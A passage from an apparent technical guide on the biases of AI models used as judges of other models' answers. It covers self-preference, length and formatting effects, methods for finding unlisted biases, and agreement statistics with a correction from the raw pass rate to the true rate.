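Soumik compared nine judging strategies, including the plain prompt, and the paper's main results cover four of the alternatives. One runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. Another adds a five-criterion rubric, and a third requires step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The combined strategy uses the rubric and the reasoning in both orders. The table shows how much three of these four changed each judge's agreement with the benchmark's labels, in percentage points. The rubric alone never changed agreement on MT-Bench by more than about 2 points.

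| Judge model | MT-Bench: both orders | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: both orders | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
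| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |

On MT-Bench, three gains remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons: Claude's with reasoning, Claude's with the combined strategy and Flash's with the combined strategy. Flash, the cheaper of the two Gemini models, had the highest agreement, 71 per cent, at about a tenth of a US cent per verdict. Claude reached 69.5 per cent at about fifteen times the cost.

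Running both orders is practitioners' most common remedy, but it lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar because it creates ties. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie there is a mistake. Extra ties could help on MT-Bench, where people had called 24 per cent of the pairs ties, while four of the five judges called only 3 or 4 per cent ties with the plain prompt. A team that wants to run both orders should first find out how often its own material contains real ties.

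Agreement with people can also improve while a bias gets worse. Under the combined strategy, Claude's agreement on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones, from −0.12 to +0.14. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the markdown preference to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it also made GPT-4o, which had almost no length preference, favor longer answers (+0.26). After adopting a remedy, a team needs to repeat all its controlled-change tests, including those for biases the remedy was not meant to affect.

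### Why old bias figures expire

Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and the judge models are now several versions old. The figures are useful for deciding what to test, but a team should not assume that its own judge has the same biases. Position bias, one of the first problems Zheng and colleagues described in 2023, had almost disappeared in Soumik's five judges. Length bias differed by model, so subtracting points for length would help with Llama but make Claude worse. GPT-4o's results also changed under a new prompt, even though the model was the same.

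Newer judge models also have faults. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) kept both the response and the rule fixed and changed only how many other rules accompanied it. In one case, an AI assistant had told a parent that melatonin, a sleep aid, was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked a long document containing the same rule.

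In every model that Liao and colleagues tested, such contradictions became more common as the set of rules grew, and almost all of them were toward leniency. Prompting for structured reasoning did not reliably help, though clearer rules and further training did. Peng and colleagues had already found that judge models lose accuracy when they mark several criteria at once. The tendency toward leniency is a new finding and more worrying, because a safety team could make its evaluator more permissive by adding rules.

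### Padded and off-topic answers in tests taken by people

Automated scoring of students' writing is much older than language models, and one of its best-known weaknesses was favoring longer responses. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite an earlier system that raised scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6 when the text of a response was repeated. They tested whether a newer system has the same weakness. The newer system scores a test of personal and professional skills, in which students explain how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between two leaders of a group project. GPT-5 models identify relevant features in each response, and a statistical formula turns those features into a score from 1 to 5, which spelling and style should not affect.

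The researchers altered 545 real responses, which had an average score of 3.11, and scored them again. The effect size in the table is Cohen's d, the change in the average score measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Change to the response | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| The whole response appears twice | 2.82 | −0.24 |
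| Added sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgemental | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Response to a different question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Response to a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

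Adding a summary of the scenario made responses 77 per cent longer but did not change the average score, and repeating the whole response lowered it, which is strong evidence against length bias. Rewriting the responses for a reader at about third-grade level lowered scores by only 0.19 of a standard deviation. Adding the stock phrase was the only trick that raised scores, though only slightly, and test coaches could easily teach it. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such phrase, so several together might have a larger effect.

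The off-topic responses reverse the usual test, because here the change should affect the score. Without such a check, an evaluator that gives everyone a 3 would pass every test for bias. Scores fell sharply, but 65 per cent of the responses about a different skill still received more than the minimum, as did 87 per cent of those about the same skill. A student with a well-rehearsed answer about teamwork could therefore earn some credit on a question that the answer doesn't address.

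Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test. They also report average effects, not the share of individual scores that changed. An average change of 0.01 rules out a general shift up or down, but some students could have gained half a point while others lost half a point.

### Why choosing one's own answer proves little

Self-preference is harder to test because changing the author also changes the answer. Suppose a judge model compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and prefers its own 70 times. The judge could be biased, or its answers could be better.

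Independent quality labels help to separate a judge's bias towards its own answers from real differences in quality. Suppose people who don't know which system wrote each answer find the judge's own answer better on 60 of 100 questions and a rival's better on 40. The judge chooses its own answer on 54 of the 60 and on 16 of the 40, or 70 in total. The net difference is 10 percentage points in its own favour, because it gave itself 16 undeserved wins and missed 6 deserved ones.

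In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this correction using labels from a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Such labels are cheap, but the panel may share the judge's weaknesses, and Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might give better labels. Labels are more reliable in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. According to a summary of *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), stronger models chose their own answers on such tasks mainly because those answers were better.

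Even the 16 undeserved wins may not be self-preference. A model usually finds the questions it answers wrongly hard, and it may be equally bad at judging other models' answers to them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a control for this. On the questions where the judge's own answer was worse, that answer was replaced with another model's inferior answer, and the judge compared again. If the judge chooses the replacement on 13 of the 40 questions in the example, only 3 of the 16 undeserved wins depend on who wrote the answer.

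They reproduced the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference originally measured exceeded the control, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5 per cent chance of winning on average, but gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance. GPT-4 behaved similarly with news summaries.

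Some excess remains after the control, however, and it grows with model size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the excess for the Qwen2.5 family rose steadily from 2.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter version to 19.3 points in the 72-billion-parameter version. The largest model got only 50 questions wrong, so its figure is less certain than the others. These are all older models, but the upward trend gives little reason to be less concerned about newer ones. The control could also subtract too much, because if the replacement answer comes from a related model, any preference for the whole family is removed along with the noise.

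Researchers can also study the cause of self-preference by disguising who wrote an answer. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, which suggests that judge models respond to their own phrasing. Paraphrasing the whole answer could reverse the improvement. But Roytburg and colleagues reran this set-up with three models and found no self-preference left in two of them after the control. In those two cases, the self-preference that the disguise reduced may have been mostly noise.

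### Twenty models and their own answers

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if they scored within 0.25 of each other. Each model then judged its own answers against their equals, in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. As a baseline, the same model judged equal pairs written by other models, with one answer in each pair designated as the target.

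| Judge model | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose the target in others' pairs | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear difference. The three DeepSeek models each fell into a different group, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next. More capable models were not reliably fairer. Llama-3.2-3B hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders, so it had almost no stable preferences to measure, which is why it appears perfectly fair. Yang and colleagues avoid mistaking such inconsistency for fairness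 by separately testing whether each model can recognise a clearly better answer.

The method has two weaknesses. Scores from GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 on average, more than twice the largest gap the method treats as equal, so many of the pairs it treats as equal probably weren't equal in quality. Human experts agreed with the method on 79.8 per cent of deliberately difficult pairs, which is respectable but leaves room for real differences in quality.

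The baseline also fails to remove general preferences for length or style, though Yang and colleagues say it removes them. It corrects only for how consistent a judge is. Nothing distinguishes the target from the other answer in a baseline pair, so the target should win about half of the pairs in which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge favours. A model that writes in bullet points and also rewards them in everyone's answers would therefore still appear to favour itself. This may account for much of LongCat's 30.7 points, and Claude's negative score could mean that it tends to reward a style it doesn't write in.

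As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5 per cent among the models with the largest biases.

### AI-written job applications

A test with several judges can distinguish a model's preference for its own work from a preference for its style that all the judges share. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for the same 500 candidate-job pairs. Nine of the models then scored all the letters from 1 to 10, with and without the candidate's CV. For each candidate, the researchers compared each letter's score with the same evaluator's average for all 11 letters.

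With the CV attached, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters 0.22 points more than its average, GPT-5-mini gave its own 0.19 more and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14 more. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference. These differences are small on a ten-point scale, and the other evaluators also gave higher scores to most of the same letters. Across all nine evaluators, Gemini's letters received an average bonus of 0.12 points, which accounts for nearly all of Gemini's apparent self-preference. GPT-5-mini's letters also received an average bonus of 0.12, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's received 0.10, so those two models seem to favour their own letters somewhat.

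The evaluators' shared preference had larger consequences. All of them marked down letters from two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues simulated shortlists in which the 25 stronger candidates for a job used one writing model and the 25 weaker candidates used another. Even when everybody used the same model, some weaker candidates overtook stronger ones, at an average rate of 8.2 per cent, and the researchers subtracted this baseline. In the worst pairing, with Llama-3.1-8B writing for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, a further 7.3 per cent of the stronger candidates, or nearly two of the 25, lost their places.

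The experiment keeps the candidate the same but not the quality of the letter. Closely matching the job advertisement raised a letter's scores the most, and a human recruiter might reward that too. Measurable features of the text, such as readability and how well it matched the advertisement, explained almost as much of the scores as the writer's identity did, so there is little sign that the evaluators recognised particular authors. The result is still unfair to a good candidate with a weak writing tool, but a team that attributed it to self-preference would choose the wrong remedy. Switching to another company's model as the evaluator would not help much, because all the evaluators marked down the same letters.

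The amount of material the evaluators were given also changed which one looked best. Of the nine, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive to the choice of writing model when given only the letters and the least sensitive when also given the CVs. An employer who planned to use both documents but tested the evaluators on letters alone would have rejected the one best suited to the task.

An author's name can sway a judge even if the judge doesn't recognise the author's writing. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment in which attaching a model's name to a text shifted preferences by up to 50 per cent, regardless of who wrote it. Claude favoured text labelled as its own, and Gemini favoured text falsely labelled as Claude's. This bias is easy to test for by changing only the label, and easy to prevent by removing the names before judging.

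### Judges with different characters

Developers now train their models to have a particular character, meaning a set of values and dispositions. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character affected the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. Judges were no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own model family.

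Stories are a narrow test, but the result is consistent with the small effects that Roytburg and colleagues found and with most of the job-application scores. It also separates the question of whether a judge favours its own work from whether another judge would have given the same score. If the shop's assistant and its judge model come from the same company, switching to another company's judge might remove only a little self-preference and still change many verdicts.

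## Finding biases that nobody has listed

Controlled-change tests depend on a list of biases, and the lists are short. The benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases, the same number as Ye and colleagues. The largest bias Soumik measured, a preference for formatted text, had received very little research attention until then. An evaluator could have passed every test for order and length bias even if formatting determined many of its verdicts.

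### Disagreements between people and the judge

Items where people and the judge disagree are a good place to look for unlisted biases. Suppose the shop's staff grade 300 answers themselves and find 30 that they failed but the judge passed. Of these, 18 quote the policy page word for word without dealing with what the customer asked. To see whether that is unusual, the staff check the other 270 answers. If 60 per cent of those also quote the page, 18 out of 30 is to be expected. If only 15 per cent do, the staff have a candidate bias, which they can test as they tested length.

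*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 paper from Microsoft and Yonsei University, automates this search with a system called HUB-J. The input is a set of answer pairs, each with a human choice and a judge model's choice. HUB-J extracts features that a person can understand from the pairs where the two choices differ. It then measures the strength of each bias by modifying answers in the pairs where the choices agree and counting how often the judge's choice changes. Pairs with agreement suit this test because any change moves the judge away from the human choice.

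EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that researchers drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between people and models in five public datasets and compared five features of presentation.

| Feature | Mean share of judgements reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
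| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The list format had the strongest effect on GPT-4o, reversing 39.4 per cent of its judgements. (The subheading in EconoTimes gives 28.6 per cent as the mean for all five features, but the figures in the article average 16 per cent.) In a separate test on held-out cases, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6 per cent of GPT-4o's judgements.

The apparent conflict with Soumik's results, where GPT-4o had almost no preference for formatted or longer text, may partly reflect different scoring. A reversal rate counts changes in both directions, while Soumik's score subtracts one direction from the other. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list may also change what it covers, not only how it looks. The two smallest rates could be mostly noise unless the researchers subtracted the reversals caused by repeating the same comparison unchanged.

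HUB-J also estimates how much each feature contributed to a verdict and subtracts it, without retraining the judge model. This corrected about 31.8 per cent of the shifts that the biases had caused.

Mining disagreements can't reveal a bias that people share with the judge. If the shop's staff are also too lenient with friendly answers, they will agree with the judge, and those answers will never enter the pool. An auditor using this method can also mistake human errors for the judge's.

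### Candidates proposed by another model

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, called the teacher, to look for biases in the judge model. The method needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and it starts from a library of seven known biases. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one of these biases, and the judge chooses between the two answers. Whenever the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on that explanation. The teacher reads the explanations, names tendencies that could account for the errors and merges duplicates.

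To test each candidate bias, the teacher then rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, so that they display the bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias is added to the library. The cycle runs up to four times. The judge's explanations may be untrue, but this matters less here because they are used only to choose what to test.

The method confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judge models. These included overvaluing new or unusual information and preferring answers that exactly match the source text, even when a different answer is just as good. The second bias resembles the pattern in the shop's 18 answers. On average, the rewritten answers raised error rates by 6.9 points. The rise was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, although the judges had originally made the fewest errors there.

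The number of biases is probably too high, because any rise in the error rate counts, however small. Rewriting an answer changes its wording, which will change some verdicts. A candidate with no real effect could therefore raise the error rate about as often as it lowers it, and many such candidates would enter the library. The judge with 48 biases was also wrong on 48.6 per cent of the original pairs, which is close to guessing. The average rise may also be too high, because Lai and colleagues measured it on the same dataset they used to select the biases. They did check that longer or altered answers don't explain the effects. A team that borrows the method should test the surviving candidates on new pairs, and compare each with a rewrite that changes the wording without adding the feature being tested.

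### Modelling the scores

A team that already has many scores can look for biases in them without rewriting anything. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a way to do this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The input is a table with one row for each score, recording the question, the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's length. The graders should include people, and they should have scored the same answers as the judge models. Combining terms from several of the paper's examples gives a model such as

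φ = β₀ + qᵢ + gⱼ + aₖ + λⱼL + sⱼₖ

Here φ is a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. Scores from 1 to 10 are steps on that scale, separated by cutpoints, which the software estimates from the data:

log-odds(score ≤ m) = cₘ − φ

A higher φ therefore makes high scores more likely. The cutpoints can be unevenly spaced, so going from 5 to 6 can represent a different amount of improvement than going from 9 to 10.

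| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | The overall average |
| qᵢ | How well answers to question i score with all graders |
| gⱼ | How lenient grader j is |
| aₖ | How well author model k scores with all graders |
| λⱼ | How much grader j adds for each extra unit of length, L |
| sⱼₖ | What grader j adds for author k beyond everything above |

The last term measures self-preference when the grader and the author are the same model. Suppose people give model A's answers an average score of 7 and model B's an average of 6, while a judge built on model A gives them 8 and 5. The gap is 3 points in the judge's scores and 1 point in people's scores, so the 2 extra points need explaining. Neither A's real advantage nor the judge's general leniency would affect that 2-point difference.

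Leaving a variable out pushes its effect into the terms that remain. In an ordinary linear regression without length, the estimated advantage of model A over model B is

estimated advantage = true advantage + λ × d

where d is how much longer A's answers are on average. If the graders add half a point per 100 words and A writes 120 words more than B, A gains 0.6 points for its length alone. If only A's own judge rewards length, the extra points appear in sⱼₖ instead and look like self-preference. Adding a variable can mislead too. If A's answers are longer because they are more complete, a model with a length term may take away credit that A deserves.

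Most of these terms need a named feature, so they can test many suspected biases at once but can't reveal unsuspected ones. An interaction between grader and question doesn't need a named feature. It identifies the questions on which a judge departs from the other graders by more than its usual leniency would explain. It doesn't show why, but an auditor can then read the answers to those questions. Estimating the interaction requires several answers to each question.

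The model can also separate bias from noise, which a single agreement figure can't. In one example, Dubois and colleagues found that graders agreed less than chance would predict. When the researchers removed each grader's average leniency and simulated the scores again, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from some graders consistently scoring higher than others. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a later version of the work, notes that such simulations don't require regrading the answers.

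All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover effects of the expected kind, but not which biases real judges have. With real data, a team that tries fifty features will probably find a few that, by chance, seem to matter. It is also hard to separate the effects of features that occur together, such as length and bullet points. A large coefficient is best treated as a reason to run a controlled-change test.

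### Auditing with few labels

Human labels are often scarce and unevenly chosen. The shop's staff might confirm 50 of the evaluator's verdicts, mostly on well-written answers, and leave thousands unchecked. Some of the unchecked verdicts are right and others are wrong, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as wrong. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of statistical methods for data like this, where some examples are known to be good and the rest are unlabelled.

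Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, applied the idea to pairs of answers. A fixed model turns each answer into a long list of numbers. The winner of each pair is the answer people chose or, if people haven't judged the pair, the one the judge model chose. Subtracting the loser's numbers from the winner's gives an arrow pointing from the loser to the winner.

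The method then pairs the unchecked arrows with human ones that point in similar directions. It can leave some unmatched, and it estimates how many to match from how often the judge agrees with people on a held-out sample. When an arrow matches poorly, the method treats the judge's verdict as suspect and reverses it.

With Mistral-7B as the judge, agreement with people rose by 8 to 26 points on all six types of question. Qwen2.5-7B improved on four types and got slightly worse on two. Llemma-7B's agreement with people fell from 64 to 52 per cent on one small group of questions.

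The largest gain took Mistral from 37.6 to 63.5 per cent on a miscellaneous group of questions. This is only slightly better than reversing every one of Mistral's original verdicts, which would have produced about 62.4 per cent because the data contained no ties.

The method assumes that better answers differ from worse ones in roughly one direction, and that biases point in an unrelated direction. Length probably breaks the second assumption, because complete answers are often longer. The fixed model is a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, so any bias it learned in training could enter the audit. Zhang and colleagues propose that future work remove the reliance on a reward model and allow several directions of quality.

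The output is a list of suspect verdicts, with no description of what they have in common. The shop may do best to use the list to choose which 50 answers the staff read next. Reversing the verdicts automatically would be riskier, because agreement fell in some groups.

### Looking inside the judge model

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), an auditor can record what happens inside the model as it judges. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) did this with three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

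The researchers began with 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and altered the presentation of the answers in seven ways. One alteration put "GPT-2:" in front of an answer, and another added a note that 87 per cent of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Seven judge models, including four that the researchers did not examine internally, scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered average scores by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Most favourable cues had little effect, but some lowered scores. For example, a note that 92 per cent of reviewers had found an answer helpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by about 0.46 points on average.

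To locate the bias, Xu and colleagues compared each model's hidden states (the lists of numbers passed from one layer to the next) for the plain and altered versions of the same answer. They took the cases where the score had moved by at least two points and found the typical direction in which the hidden states differed. Each kind of bias had its own small set of directions, which became clearer in the later layers.

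Changing the hidden state along these directions did change the scores. The intervention was

h′ = h + αv

where h is the hidden state at one layer, v is the bias direction and α sets the strength. Adding the direction while the model judged a plain answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the model judged an altered answer brought the score back close to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. Directions taken from a different bias had less than half the effect of the correct one but still far more than a random one, so the biases seem to share part of their mechanism. The researchers tested three unfavourable cues in this way. They conclude that the direction is enough to control the score, and leave open whether the model normally reaches its biased scores by that route.

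The same directions can be used to predict bad verdicts. A simple formula based on them estimated which altered answers would lose at least a point, and it was tested on three benchmarks that had not been used to find the directions. Given one answer that lost at least a point and one that didn't, the formula ranked them correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a language model that read only the text. A more complex predictor, which also used how far the hidden state was from its normal range, did better on familiar benchmarks but was right only 75 per cent of the time on the new ones.

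The directions came from seven known biases, so a detector built on them is limited to those biases, although the overlap between them might help it catch a closely related one. Measuring distance from the normal range doesn't require a list of biases, but it can flag a new subject as easily as a new bias. Neither method works on a closed judge model unless the provider cooperates.

### Deciding whether a pattern is a bias

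A feature that changes scores may be part of what makes an answer good. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6 per cent of judgements in HUB-J's tests, but a customer who asks how to return a parcel probably needs instructions more than a general explanation. Correcting for that preference as if it were a bias would make the evaluator worse.

It helps to check whether the same change also sways careful human graders, though people disagree with each other and have biases of their own. Whether a preference is a fault can also depend on the evaluator's purpose. A bulleted list may help a customer who reads the shop's answer on a screen but be useless to one who hears it over the phone.

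Accuracy doesn't always settle the question either. Answers from GPT-2 are usually worse than answers from recent models, so a judge that marks down any answer labeled GPT-2 might be right more often. But it would also mark down a good answer because of its label, when its job was to assess the text. A regression can't determine whether that is acceptable, because it depends on what the score is for.

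Somebody therefore has to decide and write the decision in the evaluator record. For the 18 answers that quoted the policy page, the shop's entry might read: "Copying the policy counts as a fault unless the customer asked for the exact terms. The head of customer service decided this after reading all 18 answers. We should review this rule if the assistant starts taking phone calls." An outsider who disagrees can apply a different rule to the logged verdicts and see how much the pass rate changes.

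## Measuring errors against human judgement and correcting the score

Once the shop's staff have settled what counts as a fault, they can compare the evaluator's verdicts with their own and count its mistakes. The 300 answers they graded earlier can serve as a calibration set, meaning a set of items that both people and the evaluator have labelled. The staff passed 200 of those answers and failed 100.

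| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Staff fail | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

Sensitivity, written q1, is the share of good work that the evaluator passes, here 180/200 or 0.9. Specificity, written q0, is the share of bad work that it fails, here 70/100 or 0.7. Youden's J combines the two:

J = q1 + q0 − 1

The shop's evaluator has a J of 0.6, which equals its pass rate on good answers (90 per cent) minus its pass rate on bad ones (30 per cent). A perfect evaluator has a J of 1, while one that passes everything or decides by coin toss has a J of 0.

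### Why raw agreement flatters a lenient evaluator

The staff and the evaluator agree on 250 of the 300 answers, or 83 per cent. If θ is the share of work that is really good, raw agreement is

agreement = θq1 + (1 − θ)q0

so when nearly all the work is good, specificity hardly affects the figure. Suppose the staff have to choose between two evaluators, one lenient and one balanced.

| | Lenient | Balanced |
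|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Raw agreement, if 90% of answers are good | 90% | 85% |
| Kappa, if 90% of answers are good | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Kappa, if 50% of answers are good | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| J, in either case | 0.18 | 0.70 |

Raw agreement favours the lenient evaluator, which misses four bad answers out of five. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, favours the balanced one. Its formula is

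κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the evaluator assigned the same number of passes at random. In the shop's calibration set, the staff pass 67 per cent of answers and the evaluator passes 70 per cent, so by chance both would pass an answer 47 per cent of the time and both would fail it 10 per cent of the time. That makes pₑ 0.57 and κ about 0.62.

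Kappa has its own drawback, because it varies with the mix of good and bad work. In the table, the balanced evaluator makes errors at the same rates in both rows, but its kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.46 when most of the answers are good. Two teams could therefore report very different kappas for equally accurate evaluators. J doesn't depend on this mix, which is why *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), by Collot, Fraser and colleagues, argues for using it to choose judges. Balanced accuracy, the average that Peng and colleagues used to score judge models, equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks evaluators in the same order as J.

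J still doesn't show which kind of mistake an evaluator tends to make. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 has a J of 0.6, and so does one with those two values swapped. The first would let 35% of the shop's wrong answers through, while the second would send 35% of its good answers for needless human review. That difference would matter a good deal to the shop, so the evaluator record should include the four counts along with any summary figure.

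High agreement among judge models is no substitute for human labels. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents' use of tools, agreement between judges rose from 79.1 to 92.6 per cent when they were no longer given the correct answer. The paper attributes the increase to verdicts clustering, not to real consensus. The increase remained after correcting for chance, with kappa rising from 0.42 to 0.56. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a version of kappa for graded scores and found that judges consistently agreed with each other more than with the labels.

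### Unreported choices that change the figure

A team can get quite different agreement figures from the same verdicts, depending on how it handles ties, unreadable output and abstentions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on automated evaluators and found that the papers rarely explained these choices.

In one of their worked examples, the measured agreement depends on how abstentions are handled. A judge and a human each label 100 items as "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". Leaving out every item on which either abstained gives 71 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Counting abstentions as "unmet" gives 70 per cent and 0.39, and keeping them as a third category gives 60 per cent and 0.37. The 71 per cent covers only the 70 items that both judged, so readers need to see that item count beside it.

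The way ties are counted can affect measured agreement far more. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to compare simulated interviews. In one set of comparisons, the two judges gave the same verdict 30.5 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 86.5 per cent when a tie from either judge counted as agreement with any verdict.

When a rubric has several criteria, a team must also choose between averaging the kappas for each criterion and pooling all the verdicts into one table to calculate a single kappa. Suppose an evaluator has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy criterion that most answers meet, and 0.2 on a hard one that few answers meet. The average is 0.55, but Rao and Callison-Burch calculate a pooled kappa near 0.85. The pooled figure gives the evaluator credit for passing more answers on the easy criterion than on the hard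 one, which doesn't show how well it applies the hard one.

Some papers seem to offer more evidence than they have because they report several statistics that are always equal on pass-or-fail verdicts: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews coefficient. Kappa can differ a little from these. It is the same when the evaluator and the people pass the same share of items, and closer to zero otherwise.

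Each of these figures also needs a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original items and measures how much the result varies. It should sample whole answers, with all their criteria, because a judge that misreads an answer can score several criteria wrongly. Small samples are a serious problem. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found "fair" agreement between judge models and a legal expert, but it used only 30 documents, and bootstrap intervals showed that the figures were unreliable.

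### From the raw pass rate to the true one

Once a team has estimated sensitivity and specificity, it can work out how much they distort the evaluator's pass rate. Of all the answers, a share θ is good, and the evaluator passes a fraction q1 of those. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is bad, and it wrongly passes a fraction 1 − q0 of those. The raw pass rate p is the sum:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Suppose the old version of the shop's assistant is right 40 per cent of the time and the new version 50 per cent. With q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.7, the old version's pass rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 54 per cent. The new version's is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60 per cent. Both pass rates overstate how often the assistant is right, and the real improvement of 10 points appears as only 6.

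Collecting the terms in θ shows why the gap shrinks:

p = θJ + (1 − q0)

A difference in true quality reaches the pass rate multiplied by J, here 0.6. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

which turns 54 per cent back into (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6, or 40 per cent, and 60 per cent back into 50. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for a medical problem, estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to judge models.

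The raw score can also be too low. For this evaluator, the two kinds of error cancel out when 75 per cent of the answers are good. Above that point the score understates quality, because the evaluator fails more good answers by mistake than it passes bad ones. An assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time would score 84 per cent.

### The interval, and which answers to label

The corrected figure is only as good as the estimates of q1 and q0, which come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for this. Its standard error is

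SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m₀ + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m₁ ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

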